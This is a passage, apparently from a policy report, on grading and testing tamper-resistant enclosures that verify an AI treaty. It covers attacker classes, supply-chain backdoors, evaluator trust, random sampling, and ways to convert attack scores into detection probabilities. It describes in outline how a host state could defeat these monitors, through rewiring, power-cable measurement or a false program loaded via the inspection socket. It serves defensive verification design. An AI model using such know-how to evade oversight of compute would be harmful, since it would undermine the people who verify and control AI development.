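| 5 | Leading cyber agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

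RAND also defines five security levels. A system at a given level can probably stop most operations of the class with the same number.

The 31-point attack needs two experts for a few months and machines that cost less than 200,000 euros each, which is well within class 3. A chip can therefore pass at AVA_VAN.5 and still be broken by a well-organised criminal group, two classes below the attacker that treaty verification hardware has to withstand. AVA_VAN.5 is not equivalent to RAND's level 5, even though both are the fifth of five levels.

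RAND's security levels don't transfer well to a verification device either. They describe a whole organisation, including its networks and staff, and assume that the building's owner is the defender. With a verification device, the host state controls many of the protections that would stop a class 5 thief.

The attacker classes are more useful because they are described in people, months and dollars, which mean the same thing to everyone. A laboratory could report these quantities beside its score. For the example enclosure, it might estimate that developing the rewiring attack takes five specialists six months and $800,000, and that defeating 20 enclosures takes one expert another 20 working days. An inspectorate would learn more from that estimate than from "32 (Moderate)", and could see that a class 4 operation has far more people and money than the attack requires.

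### Resistance or evidence

Proposals for AI verification differ on what they require of hardware facing a state attacker. O'Gara and colleagues want devices to resist both physical attacks and attacks that leave the case closed, and they list protection against states as an open challenge.

Some mechanisms need to prevent a state from tampering with them. Under offline licensing, for example, a chip works only while it has a valid licence. If a state removes the licence check, detecting this later can't undo the computing it has already done.

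It is hard to tell when a device has met the demand, because neither Common Criteria nor FIPS 140 has a grade for resisting a state. If a team of evaluators fails to break a device in three months, that is weak evidence about what 100 people could do in a year. One hardware-security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every hardware security module they ever got hold of. That is one person's recollection, and it is hard to reconcile with the four unbroken devices that Petrie and Aarne counted.

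Ansari argues that absolute resistance is the wrong standard and divides attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors mostly look for flaws in software and licence checks. Well-resourced non-state groups can also measure a chip's power consumption or disturb its voltage. States can open chips, probe them and edit their circuits. For the first two tiers, cheating should cost more than complying. For states, it is enough for tampering to leave evidence, as in the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

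The lower tiers do not separate attackers cleanly by capability. O'Gara and colleagues point out that each of the leading AI developers spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more on its work, so a company like that could hire better attackers than most non-state groups could. A grader should assume that a company will pay for a physical attack if the software is sound and the attack costs less than complying, even if Ansari is right that companies usually prefer software tricks.

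The case for demanding only evidence from states rests largely on scale. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable state to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. If each chip takes ten working days, ten thousand chips would take more than 400 person-years, which would be a very large secret programme. But if each enclosure has only one guarantee processor and defeating 20 enclosures is enough, the work takes 200 working days, less than a year for one person. The argument is therefore strong for a device built into every chip but much weaker for the example enclosure, and it also depends on exploitation staying slow.

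Ansari's preference for evidence doesn't remove the need for resistance. ENISA's catalogue includes firing a shaped charge, a small explosive that drives a jet through the case, to disable the circuits before they can erase anything. That attack could succeed completely against a licensing device. Against the example enclosure, it would leave a hole that the host state had to repair well enough to pass X-rays and electrical tests, and the definition of defeat already counts that repair as part of the attack. But if a skilled team could make the repair in an afternoon, the enclosure would provide very little evidence of tampering. The inspectorate for a treaty that only counts computation can accept a breakable enclosure, but it still has to know how hard an invisible repair is.

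The nuclear comparison also understates the difficulty somewhat. If an IAEA seal is broken, inspectors can measure the material behind it and see whether any is missing. An unreported training run leaves nothing comparable to measure. Power records or other traces might reveal it, but only if someone collected them at the time.

Ansari considers supply-chain sabotage the greater danger from states. Someone could hide a backdoor in the design or add it at the factory, and one successful operation can affect a whole production run. A grade offers little protection against this because evaluators look for weaknesses they can trigger, and a good backdoor might open only for a secret 128-bit number. Although the backdoor could take years to plant, an attacker might use it in seconds without disturbing the device's case.

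### Whose laboratory

The possibility of sabotage makes the choice of evaluator much more sensitive than it is for a bank card. An evaluator's competence is easier to check than its honesty. For example, ENISA requires evaluators of security boxes to understand how manufacturers qualify and test their technology. But a government laboratory could meet every such requirement while under orders to keep its best attack secret.

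Both states have a reason to hide flaws in the devices. In a treaty between equals, each state hosts inspections at home and conducts them abroad, and Baker and colleagues want all parties to use the same device designs. A laboratory that discovers a flaw can therefore report it to protect its own country from being cheated, or stay silent to help its own country cheat. Neither state can tell from a favourable report by the other's laboratory which choice it made.

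Sharing the report is also a problem because it could give the host state the laboratory's script for repeating an attack. After the rescoring, the rewiring attack has 19 points for identification and 13 for exploitation, and a host state with the script would only have to do the exploitation.

The EU rules avoid this difficulty by assuming that the evaluators are trustworthy. Under ENISA's smartcard rules, a developer can share secrets with an authorised laboratory or certification body without losing any points for knowledge, because authorisation includes a check that the recipient can protect such information. The assumption fails if one of the laboratories answers to the host state, because the laboratory and the attacker are then no longer separate parties.

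The developer could fix most flaws outside the silicon before anyone circulates the script, but the corrected enclosure would need at least some retesting. The laboratory could also release the points for each factor and withhold the instructions, though a suspicious state might not believe a score it couldn't reproduce. Full disclosure to both sides seems better once the developer has fixed a flaw. Before that, the inspectorate needs at least to know that the flaw exists, so it doesn't rely on the affected enclosures.

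### The limits of mutual recognition

Governments already accept one another's Common Criteria certificates. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) counts 31 members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement in March 2021, of which 17 issued certificates and 14 only accepted them.

The arrangement doesn't require members to recognise certificates at the level a verification device needs. Since its revision in 2014, members have had to recognise certificates only up to EAL2, which includes AVA_VAN.2, or up to the requirements of EAL4, which include AVA_VAN.3, if the product follows a protection profile that members developed together. If the example enclosure earned an AVA_VAN.5 certificate in Germany, the arrangement wouldn't require the United States to accept the AVA_VAN.5 result, although both countries are members. The EU's scheme covers higher levels, but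 it binds only EU members.

China was not among the 31 members, but it has its own evaluation bodies and a national standard, GB/T 18336, based on the same criteria. While China remains outside, neither it nor the United States has to accept the other's certificates at any level. The criteria would still give engineers from both countries shared terms for discussing a target of evaluation or an attack path.

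Chinese membership in the Common Criteria recognition arrangement would make only a limited difference. The arrangement's level limit would still exclude the grades that matter against a state attacker, and it exists mainly to save vendors the cost of repeating an evaluation in every country. It also depends on members trusting each other's laboratories to be honest, and states with that much trust would have less need for verification devices.

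### Joint evaluation

A treaty would therefore need its own procedure, in which both states examine the same version of the device. Each state could run its own laboratory, with the same samples, documents and deadline as the other. The laboratories would probably disagree about some scores, and no certification body has authority over both governments to settle those disagreements.

The two states would avoid much of the argument if they agreed that either can lower the grade by demonstrating an attack, but neither can raise it by insisting that the attack is difficult. Demonstrations are hard to fake if both sides choose the sample and watch. A state could abuse the rule by producing one minor attack after another to delay the treaty, so the negotiators would have to agree beforehand which score is good enough.

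The rule can't force a state to reveal an attack it hopes to use. Outside teams could reduce this risk, since a university group may be able to find the same flaw a government has found, but they would need generous rewards. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, companies that pay for reports of hardware flaws rarely offer more than $100,000, and leading research laboratories are seldom invited to test hardware. A government that wanted to cheat could easily outbid that, so a treaty fund might have to offer millions for a complete attack.

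Even a well-funded joint evaluation would leave some doubt, because it can give both sides the same list of flaws but can't show that the list is complete. Arms-control researchers have tried for about three decades to build electronics that rival states can both trust, and there is still no accepted way to prove that a device contains no hidden weakness.

### Opening units at random

An evaluation also doesn't establish whether the enclosures in the racks match the one tested in the laboratory. A factory could build 1,000 enclosures that look the same but contain a different chip. As a safeguard, the manufacturer delivers more units than the site needs, the inspectorate picks some at random to take apart, and the rest go into service. The manufacturer can't prepare genuine units just for the examination because it doesn't know which ones the inspectorate will choose.

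Host states have a similar interest, since the device might contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues suggest that hosts should also scan the devices and take a random sample apart. Both sides can draw their samples from the same delivery. They should do this before anyone installs the accelerators, because eight accelerators at $30,000 each would add $240,000 to the cost of every enclosure destroyed.

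Examining the guarantee processor is the hard part. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so stripping and scanning it takes a long time. Baker and colleagues propose speeding this up by stripping many copies of the chip, each down to a different layer. The examiners could also look only at the part that holds the keys. They would then have to compare the scans with the published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Some known sabotage methods change only the chemical treatment of the silicon, and that change is very hard to see even under an electron microscope.

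Random selection works best against a backdoor in every unit, because examining a single chip may expose it. It is much weaker if the manufacturer altered only the few units that a host state needs. It also doesn't help if the attack happens after delivery, so the inspectorate would have to draw some units from the racks as well.

None of these examinations can detect a copied signing key. If the manufacturer loaded the keys at the factory and kept copies, its government could forge reports from every chip, even though each chip matched its design. The specification should require each enclosure to generate its own key internally after installation, with both sides present, and never to release it.

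## Turning a grade into a detection probability

Suppose the designer of the example enclosure has to choose between two cases. One has a single barrier that a laboratory has graded High. The other has two barriers graded Moderate, and an attacker has to get through both. The inspectorate wants the case that is more likely to reveal an attack, so an analyst assigns detection probabilities of 0.9 to High and 0.5 to Moderate. If the two Moderate barriers work independently, the chance that at least one reveals the attack is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, so the single High barrier looks better.

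A second analyst assigns 0.6 to High and 0.55 to Moderate. The chance that at least one of the two Moderate barriers reveals the attack is now 1 − 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.80, against 0.6 for the High barrier, so the designer should choose the case with two Moderate barriers. Both analysts rank High above Moderate, and the grades give only that ranking, so nobody can tell from the certificates which analyst is right.

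If a High barrier reveals an attack with probability h and a Moderate one with probability m, two independent Moderate barriers are more likely to reveal it than one High barrier whenever h is less than 2m − m². The grades imply only that h is greater than m, which isn't enough to tell whether this condition holds. The formula also assumes that the barriers are independent. If the same technique defeats both Moderate barriers, the second adds nothing, and the High barrier is better under either analyst's numbers. A host state with 50 spare enclosures to practise on would look for such a technique.

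Some cases can be compared without numbers. If the barriers are independent, a case with one High and one Moderate barrier is stronger than a case with two Moderate ones, as long as the analyst assigns High a higher detection probability than Moderate. But most real designs trade a higher grade in one place against more protection in another, and comparing those requires numbers.

### Arithmetic with grades

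The usual explanation for this problem comes from a psychology paper, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which sorts scales by which calculations are valid on their numbers. On an ordinal scale, such as the scale of hardness for minerals, any renumbering that preserves the order is as good as the original. An average of ordinal numbers is wrong to the extent that the steps between them are unequal. On a ratio scale, such as hours or kilograms, zero means none, and one value can be twice another.

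*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) summarises Stevens's rule as allowing only statistics that stay the same when one equally legitimate set of numbers replaces another. Comparing two cables by length follows this rule, because the longer cable is longer in both inches and centimetres. The calculation for the two cases breaks it, because replacing 0.9 and 0.5 with 0.6 and 0.55 reverses the answer.

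Statisticians have argued about the rule ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who apply the rule ignore the classical objections and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that forbidden calculations have "a kind of pragmatic sanction", because they often lead to useful results. This is a fair defence where someone can check the results, as a psychologist can by testing whether averages of ordinal test scores predict anything. Nobody can yet check a detection probability for a verification enclosure, because there are no detected and undetected attacks to compare it with.

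Calculations with grades have gone wrong in other fields. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a table that scores a risk by combining a category for how often it happens with a category for how much harm it does. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example by Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible harm, so the first leak's overall score is only medium. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

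Mistakes like this are most likely when the rarest events do the most harm. In that case, according to *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, converting such a matrix to numbers can reverse the ranking and give worse results than choosing at random. Attacks on a treaty's hardware follow the same pattern, since a secret attack on 20 enclosures is presumably rarer than a clumsy attempt on one, and much more serious.

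CVSS, the severity score for security flaws, has drawn similar criticism. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues report that people have questioned the CVSS formula for unintuitive features that the specification doesn't justify. They tested whether the formula captures the expert opinion of the people who maintain it, but a formula can match those opinions perfectly and still predict little about what attackers do. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* claims that the scores don't correlate with the flaws that attackers exploit.

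CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that works on software vulnerabilities, avoids the arithmetic. The design goals in its *Representing Information* keep inputs and outputs qualitative, and each output is a decision. An inspectorate could use a resistance grade in the same way, for example by refusing to rely on any enclosure below AVA_VAN.5. It would have to judge what grade is good enough, but it would not need a probability.

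### Do points measure the logarithm of effort?

Defenders of the attack potential tables can reply that the points do more than rank attacks. If each extra point multiplied the effort by the same factor, the points would form a logarithmic scale, like decibels, and a 5-point difference would represent the same ratio of effort anywhere on it.

The EU tables give this reply some support. In ENISA's security-box table, the upper limits for 1, 2 and 3 identification points are 8, 40 and 180 working hours, so each extra point means about five times as much work. In the smartcard table, specialised equipment gets 2 more points than standard equipment and has a price limit 20 times as high, a factor of about 4.5 per point.

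The general table does not follow this pattern. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of the time adds the same number of points, but in the general table later doublings add more:

| Doubling of the time limit | Extra points |
|---|---|
| One week to two weeks | 1 |
| Two weeks to one month | 2 |
| One month to two months | 3 |
| Two months to four months | 6 |

Between one month and four, the points rise by 3 per month. A 3-point difference can therefore mean twice the time, as from one month to two, or only a third more, as from three months to four.

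Even the security-box table stops being logarithmic at the top. If each added point means about five times as much work, 5 points should stand for roughly 4,000 hours, or almost two years of one person's work, but the table gives 5 points for anything above 180 hours.

The other factors have no natural unit. Stevens allows logarithms only on ratio scales. Hours and euros are on such scales, but expertise is not, because an expert is not equal to any particular number of proficient people. Breier and Hou cite Schröder and Breier, who studied attacks against machine-learning models in automated driving and concluded that no single value can express an attacker's effort.

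Adding the factors would misstate the cost of an attack even if each were a perfect logarithm. The sum of two logarithms is the logarithm of a product, but the cost of an attack is mostly a sum. An attack that takes $50,000 in wages and a $150,000 machine costs $200,000. Adding the logarithms of those two figures gives the logarithm of their product, 7.5 billion, which is not the cost of anything.

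Even if someone fixed all of this and produced a score that was exactly the logarithm of cost, the inspectorate would still not have a detection probability. Suppose two attacks each take 1,000 hours and cost the same in wages and machines. In the first, the attackers spend 990 hours practising on spare enclosures in a distant workshop and 10 beside an enclosure in use. In the second, they spend all 1,000 hours beside an enclosure in use, so inspectors have a much better chance of walking in on them.

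### Existing conversions

Two published methods turn attack potential into a probability or likelihood. The first comes from EVITA, a European research project whose method Breier and Hou list among those for assessing attacks on vehicles. In 2009 EVITA gave each of the five bands in the general table an "attack probability", from 5 for the easiest attacks to 1 for the hardest. It reasoned that fewer attackers can carry out a demanding attack, so a successful one is less likely.

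These numbers are ranks, and EVITA's rules for combining them mostly suit ranks. The combined rating is the highest one if an attacker can choose between several attacks, and the lowest if the attacker needs all of them. Both rules work on an ordinal scale because renumbering the ranks in the same order doesn't change which is highest or lowest. But the result isn't a probability in the ordinary sense. If two independent steps each succeed half the time, both succeed a quarter of the time, yet EVITA's rule would give the pair the same rating as each step alone.

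EVITA's assumptions about attackers also don't suit a treaty. The project conservatively assumed that somebody will try any attack that promises even a small benefit, and that the attack will succeed if the attacker's potential exceeds what the system can withstand. This leaves only the attacker's identity uncertain, and a treaty inspectorate already presumes the attacker is the host state. If the host state is capable of the attack, it is certain to succeed under EVITA's assumptions, whether the rating is 5 or 1.

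The second method, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI (2025), does take the particular attacker into account. The analyst scores the attack with the general table, then rates the attacker's capability and motivation, each on a five-level scale. These ratings together give a threat level from negligible to critical. For example, a host state with "formidable" capability and high motivation is a critical threat. A second table combines the threat level with the attack's score to give a likelihood in words.

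| Total in the general table | EVITA attack probability | ETSI likelihood, negligible threat | ETSI likelihood, critical threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 (Basic) | 5 | Possible | Very likely |
| 10–13 (Enhanced-Basic) | 4 | Unlikely | Very likely |
| 14–19 (Moderate) | 3 | Very unlikely | Very likely |
| 20–24 (High) | 2 | Very unlikely | Likely |
| 25 or more (Beyond High) | 1 | Very unlikely | Possible |

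Under the general table, the six-week version of the rewiring attack scored 26 points, or 22 after the rescoring for a state attacker. The rescoring raises ETSI's likelihood for a critical threat from "possible" to "likely". The method then assigns 2 to "possible" and 3 to "likely" and multiplies by the impact, which would be 3 for a serious treaty violation, so the risk rises from 6 to 9. Because 2 and 3 are only ranks, and "very likely" also counts as 3, this does not mean that the risk grew by half.

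ETSI explains "possible" as an attack whose technical requirements "are not high", which is an odd description of an attack in the hardest category, even when the attacker is a government.

ETSI's likelihood is the likelihood that an attack occurs. The chance of detection affects it only indirectly, through the attacker's motivation. According to ETSI, a merely curious attacker may hold back for fear of being linked to the attack, but a committed one is highly unlikely to be deterred by that fear. Treaty verification depends on states that cheat only if they expect to get away with it. Such a state doesn't fit anywhere on this scale, because it may want very badly to cheat and still be deterred by a good chance of exposure.

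Both conversions are based on definitions and expert judgement. EVITA based its conversion on the number of capable attackers, and ETSI used verbal descriptions of each level. Neither derived its numbers from counts of attempted, completed or detected attacks.

ETSI also warns that the scores can understate long-term risks. An attack that takes years to develop earns many points for time, so it looks unlikely, but its consequences may be critical if the defender needs even longer to develop a remedy. An inspectorate would face this problem if a host state spent several years developing an attack and replacing the enclosures then took several more.

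### The chance of interrupting an attack

An inspectorate can calculate one part of the detection probability if it knows how many hours the attackers must spend on site with an enclosure open. With the annual visits in the example specification, a host state that knows the date runs no risk of interruption. Suppose inspectors instead arrive without warning and at random times, every 720 hours (30 days) on average. The chance that at least one visit begins while an enclosure is open for t hours is

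1 − exp(−t / 720)

where exp is the exponential function. The chance that no visit begins shrinks by the same proportion with every hour that passes, and exp(−t / 720) is what remains of it after t hours.

| Hours open | Chance of a visit |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.1% |
| 40 | 5.4% |
| 180 | 22% |

The formula holds only if visits are random. If inspectors came once every calendar month, the host state could start work as soon as they left and have at least some days before the next visit. The host state must also get no warning from visa applications or hotel bookings, and its crew must be unable to close the enclosure while the inspectors wait at the gate. If closing the enclosure takes one hour and the host state can delay the inspectors for two hours, the chance of interruption is zero however long the attack takes.

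Inspectors also have to recognise what they see. The attack through the power cable, for example, could take 24 weeks of normal signatures, so there is a 99.6 per cent chance that the measuring device will be there during at least one visit. But if the host state hides it inside a wall and inspectors never look at the wiring, they won't find it.

Another assumption is that the crew works around the clock. ENISA's tables count working hours, but an enclosure can stay open for much longer. If one crew does 40 hours of work in five eight-hour shifts on consecutive days and leaves the enclosure open overnight, it is open for 104 hours, and the chance of a visit rises from 5.4 to 13 per cent. For 180 hours of work in the same shifts, the chance rises from 22 to 52 per cent. The security-box score also counts only 24 hours for resin that takes 72 hours to harden, although inspectors could arrive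 at any point in the 72. An evaluator should therefore report clock hours as well as working hours.

The host state must defeat 20 enclosures to commit a violation that matters. If each takes 40 hours and one crew attacks them one after another, the work takes 800 hours, and the chance of a visit during that time is 67 per cent. If 20 crews work at the same time, the chance is back to 5.4 per cent, but the host state needs many more trained people who keep the secret. Common Criteria scores don't distinguish between these two plans, although the first is more than ten times as likely to be interrupted.

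The inspectorate also cannot work backwards from the points to a chance of interruption. In the security-box table, an exploitation time of up to a day covers anything from one hour to eight, so the chance of interruption is between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent. For "more than a month", it ranges from 22 per cent to near certainty. The total is even less informative because 37 points could include any of the time levels. Breier and Hou mention Kamtam and colleagues, who used simulation instead of expert judgement to estimate the window of opportunity for attacks on cars. A similar simulation for a data centre could include guards' rounds, shift changes and the inspectors' journey from the gate.

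### What the later examination adds

If no visit interrupts the attack, inspectors may still recognise it when they examine the enclosure later. If p is the chance of interruption, q is the chance that a later examination reveals a completed attack, and the two are independent, the total chance of detection is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Nobody has measured q for a skilfully resealed enclosure, so the table below shows three plausible values.

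| Hours open | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11% | 51% | 90% |
| 40 | 15% | 53% | 91% |
| 180 | 30% | 61% | 92% |

At 40 hours, the total ranges from 15 to 91 per cent. A better mesh that extended the attack from 8 hours to 180 would add at most 19 percentage points, while better examination could add more than 60. The designer should therefore not spend the whole budget on the mesh before anyone has tested the examination.

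A blind trial could narrow the range. Suppose a skilled team reseals 40 enclosures and mixes them with 40 untouched ones for examiners to inspect. If the examiners recognise 30 of the 40 resealed enclosures, the best estimate of q is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 59 to 87 per cent. The total detection probability for a 40-hour attack then runs from 61 to 88 per cent. This range is still wide, but its lower end is four times as high as before.

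The untouched enclosures are just as important because they measure the false alarm rate. If the examiners wrongly report tampering in 2 of the 40, the same error rate would produce about five false alarms in an annual inspection of 100 untampered enclosures. The inspectorate would have to open all five in its own laboratory or demand stronger signs of tampering, and the stricter standard would lower q.

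The result also applies only to attackers as good as the trial team. A team that practised for a month can't show how often inspectors would recognise the work of a state that practised for years, so 75 per cent is best read as optimistic. Published times for defeating commercial seals don't help here, because they measure how quickly people get past the usual inspection, not how often a better inspection catches them.

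Independent records, such as the data centre's electricity use, might give another chance to catch the host state. But Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Classifiers that also use signals such as network traffic have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only in cloud data centres where nobody was trying to fool them. Putting 0.95 into the formula would repeat the two analysts' mistake, even though that figure was measured.

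### Nuclear practice

Nuclear security analysts have calculated detection probabilities for decades, and they keep separate the quantities that an attack potential score adds together. In the 1970s, Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption), a model that treats a break-in as a race between intruders and guards. For each step of the intruders' route, the analyst enters the chance that a sensor detects them and the time the step takes. An alarm helps only if the guards can arrive before the intruders finish.

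Suppose a fence sensor detects 90 per cent of intruders, and the alarm reaches the guards 95 per cent of the time. The guards take five minutes to arrive, and the intruders take eight to get from the fence to the material. The chance of interrupting them is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. A second sensor two minutes from the material would not raise this chance, however sensitive it was, because the guards would come too late. The full model also allows for variation in these times.

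Laboratories can measure the inputs by attacking walls with real tools and sending people past sensors. The same inputs would be useful for an enclosure, but how much the barrier helps depends on who responds. A wall that takes 40 hours to cut through is close to unbeatable when guards are five minutes away. But the guards at the data centre work for the host state and would presumably help the intruders. If the response comes from an inspectorate instead, and it visits every 720 hours on average, the same 40 hours give inspectors a 5.4 per cent chance of interrupting the intruders.

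A second difference is that EASI calculates whether guards will stop a theft, so detection after the material has gone doesn't count. An inspectorate doesn't have to stop the host state, and evidence it finds months later is still valuable if the treaty allows a penalty.

The IAEA's safeguards resemble treaty verification more closely, because the inspected state owns the site. The agency first defines how much diverted material inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly. One "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For unirradiated plutonium, the agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month. It then sets a detection probability, commonly 90 per cent where it wants a high one and 20 per cent where a low one is enough, and uses it to work out how many items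 inspectors have to check.

The usual approximation for the sample is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of items on the site, d is the number the state would have to falsify to divert a significant quantity, and β is the accepted chance of missing them all. In the example specification, the violation that matters is 20 defeated enclosures out of 1,000, so N is 1,000 and d is 20. For a detection probability of 90 per cent, β is 0.1, and inspectors have to examine 109 enclosures.

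This assumes that inspectors always recognise a defeated enclosure when they examine it. If they recognise it only with probability q, they need a larger sample:

| Chance of recognising a defeated enclosure | Enclosures to examine for a 90% detection probability |
|---|---|
| 100% | 109 |
| 90% | 121 |
| 50% | 218 |
| 10% | Impossible; examining all 1,000 gives 88% |

The negotiators could define the violation and set the deadline and the required detection probability long before the enclosure exists, as the IAEA does for nuclear material, but they would need a measured value for q to set the sample size. The calculation doesn't use the AVA_VAN level.

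When IAEA inspectors weigh a container or measure its radiation, they know the error of their instruments from repeated tests. An enclosure is more like a seal than a scale, and for seals and cameras the agency has generally judged whether the result is conclusive, without calculating a probability.

### A model report for the example enclosure

A useful report would give the inspectorate the grade and the facts it needs to do its own calculation. The report below uses the provisional ranges for the inspection socket, adjusted for a host state that has the full design and unlimited access.

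| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Device | The complete closed enclosure in one exact version, including firmware, sensors and measurement wiring |
| Defeat | The inspectorate accepts counts more than 5 per cent too low for 13 weeks, and the permitted examination finds no sign of the attack |
| Attacker | The host state, with the full design, 50 spare enclosures and undisturbed access between inspections |
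| Weakest path by score | Loading a false counting program through the inspection socket |
| Evidence for the score | Imagined; nobody has traced the socket's wiring or tried the attack |
| Identification points | Time 2–5, expertise 1–2, knowledge 0, samples 2, equipment 1–3, window 0 |
| Exploitation points | Time 0–2, expertise 0–1, knowledge 0, samples 4, equipment 2–4, window 0 |
| Total and grade | 12–23 points in the security-box table; no AVA_VAN level for now, and level 3 at most |
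| Hours on site | Estimated at 8 or fewer for each enclosure, and up to 160 for 20 enclosures one after another |
| Evidence left | Changed firmware, but no broken seal, hole or damaged mesh; the permitted examination does not include a firmware check |
| Chance of interruption | None between scheduled annual visits; up to 20 per cent for 20 enclosures if surprise visits came every 720 hours on average and inspectors recognised the attack |
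| Chance that a later examination reveals the attack | Not stated; nobody has run a trial |
| Date and expiry | October 2026; expires after a year, or earlier if the device changes or someone publishes an attack on a similar part |
| Next test | Trace the socket's wiring and try to reach the guarantee processor through it |
| Decision | Do not rely on the enclosure until the designer has closed this path or tests have ruled it out |

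The report keeps the ranges because a single total would hide how little anyone has tested. The expiry date is a matter of judgement, but some date is necessary because the attack may become easier while the certificate stays the same. The report should leave the unknown detection probability blank. If it gave 50 per cent for lack of a better figure, a negotiator could easily put that into a sampling formula and get a result that looks precise but rests on a guess.

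The report also needs an entry for the attack that is hardest to detect, which may not be the one with the lowest score. Rewiring an enclosure leaves cuts and repairs that an X-ray might show, but measuring the power cable leaves no trace on the enclosure. A host state that fears exposure more than expense could reasonably choose the power cable attack even if it scored 10 points higher. The evaluators should therefore estimate, for every attack path on their list, the hours on site and the evidence it would leave.

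Later versions could include probabilities for particular paths. Suppose the designer disconnects the socket from the guarantee processor, and examiners in a blind trial of the rewiring attack recognise 30 of 40 attacked enclosures, as described above. Inspectors who examine 100 of the 1,000 enclosures would then have roughly a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one of 20 rewired ones, or between 70 and 84 per cent after allowing for the size of the trial. The report could state that figure along with the name of the attacking team, the time it had to practise and the instruments the examiners used. It would still list the probability for the power cable as "not stated".
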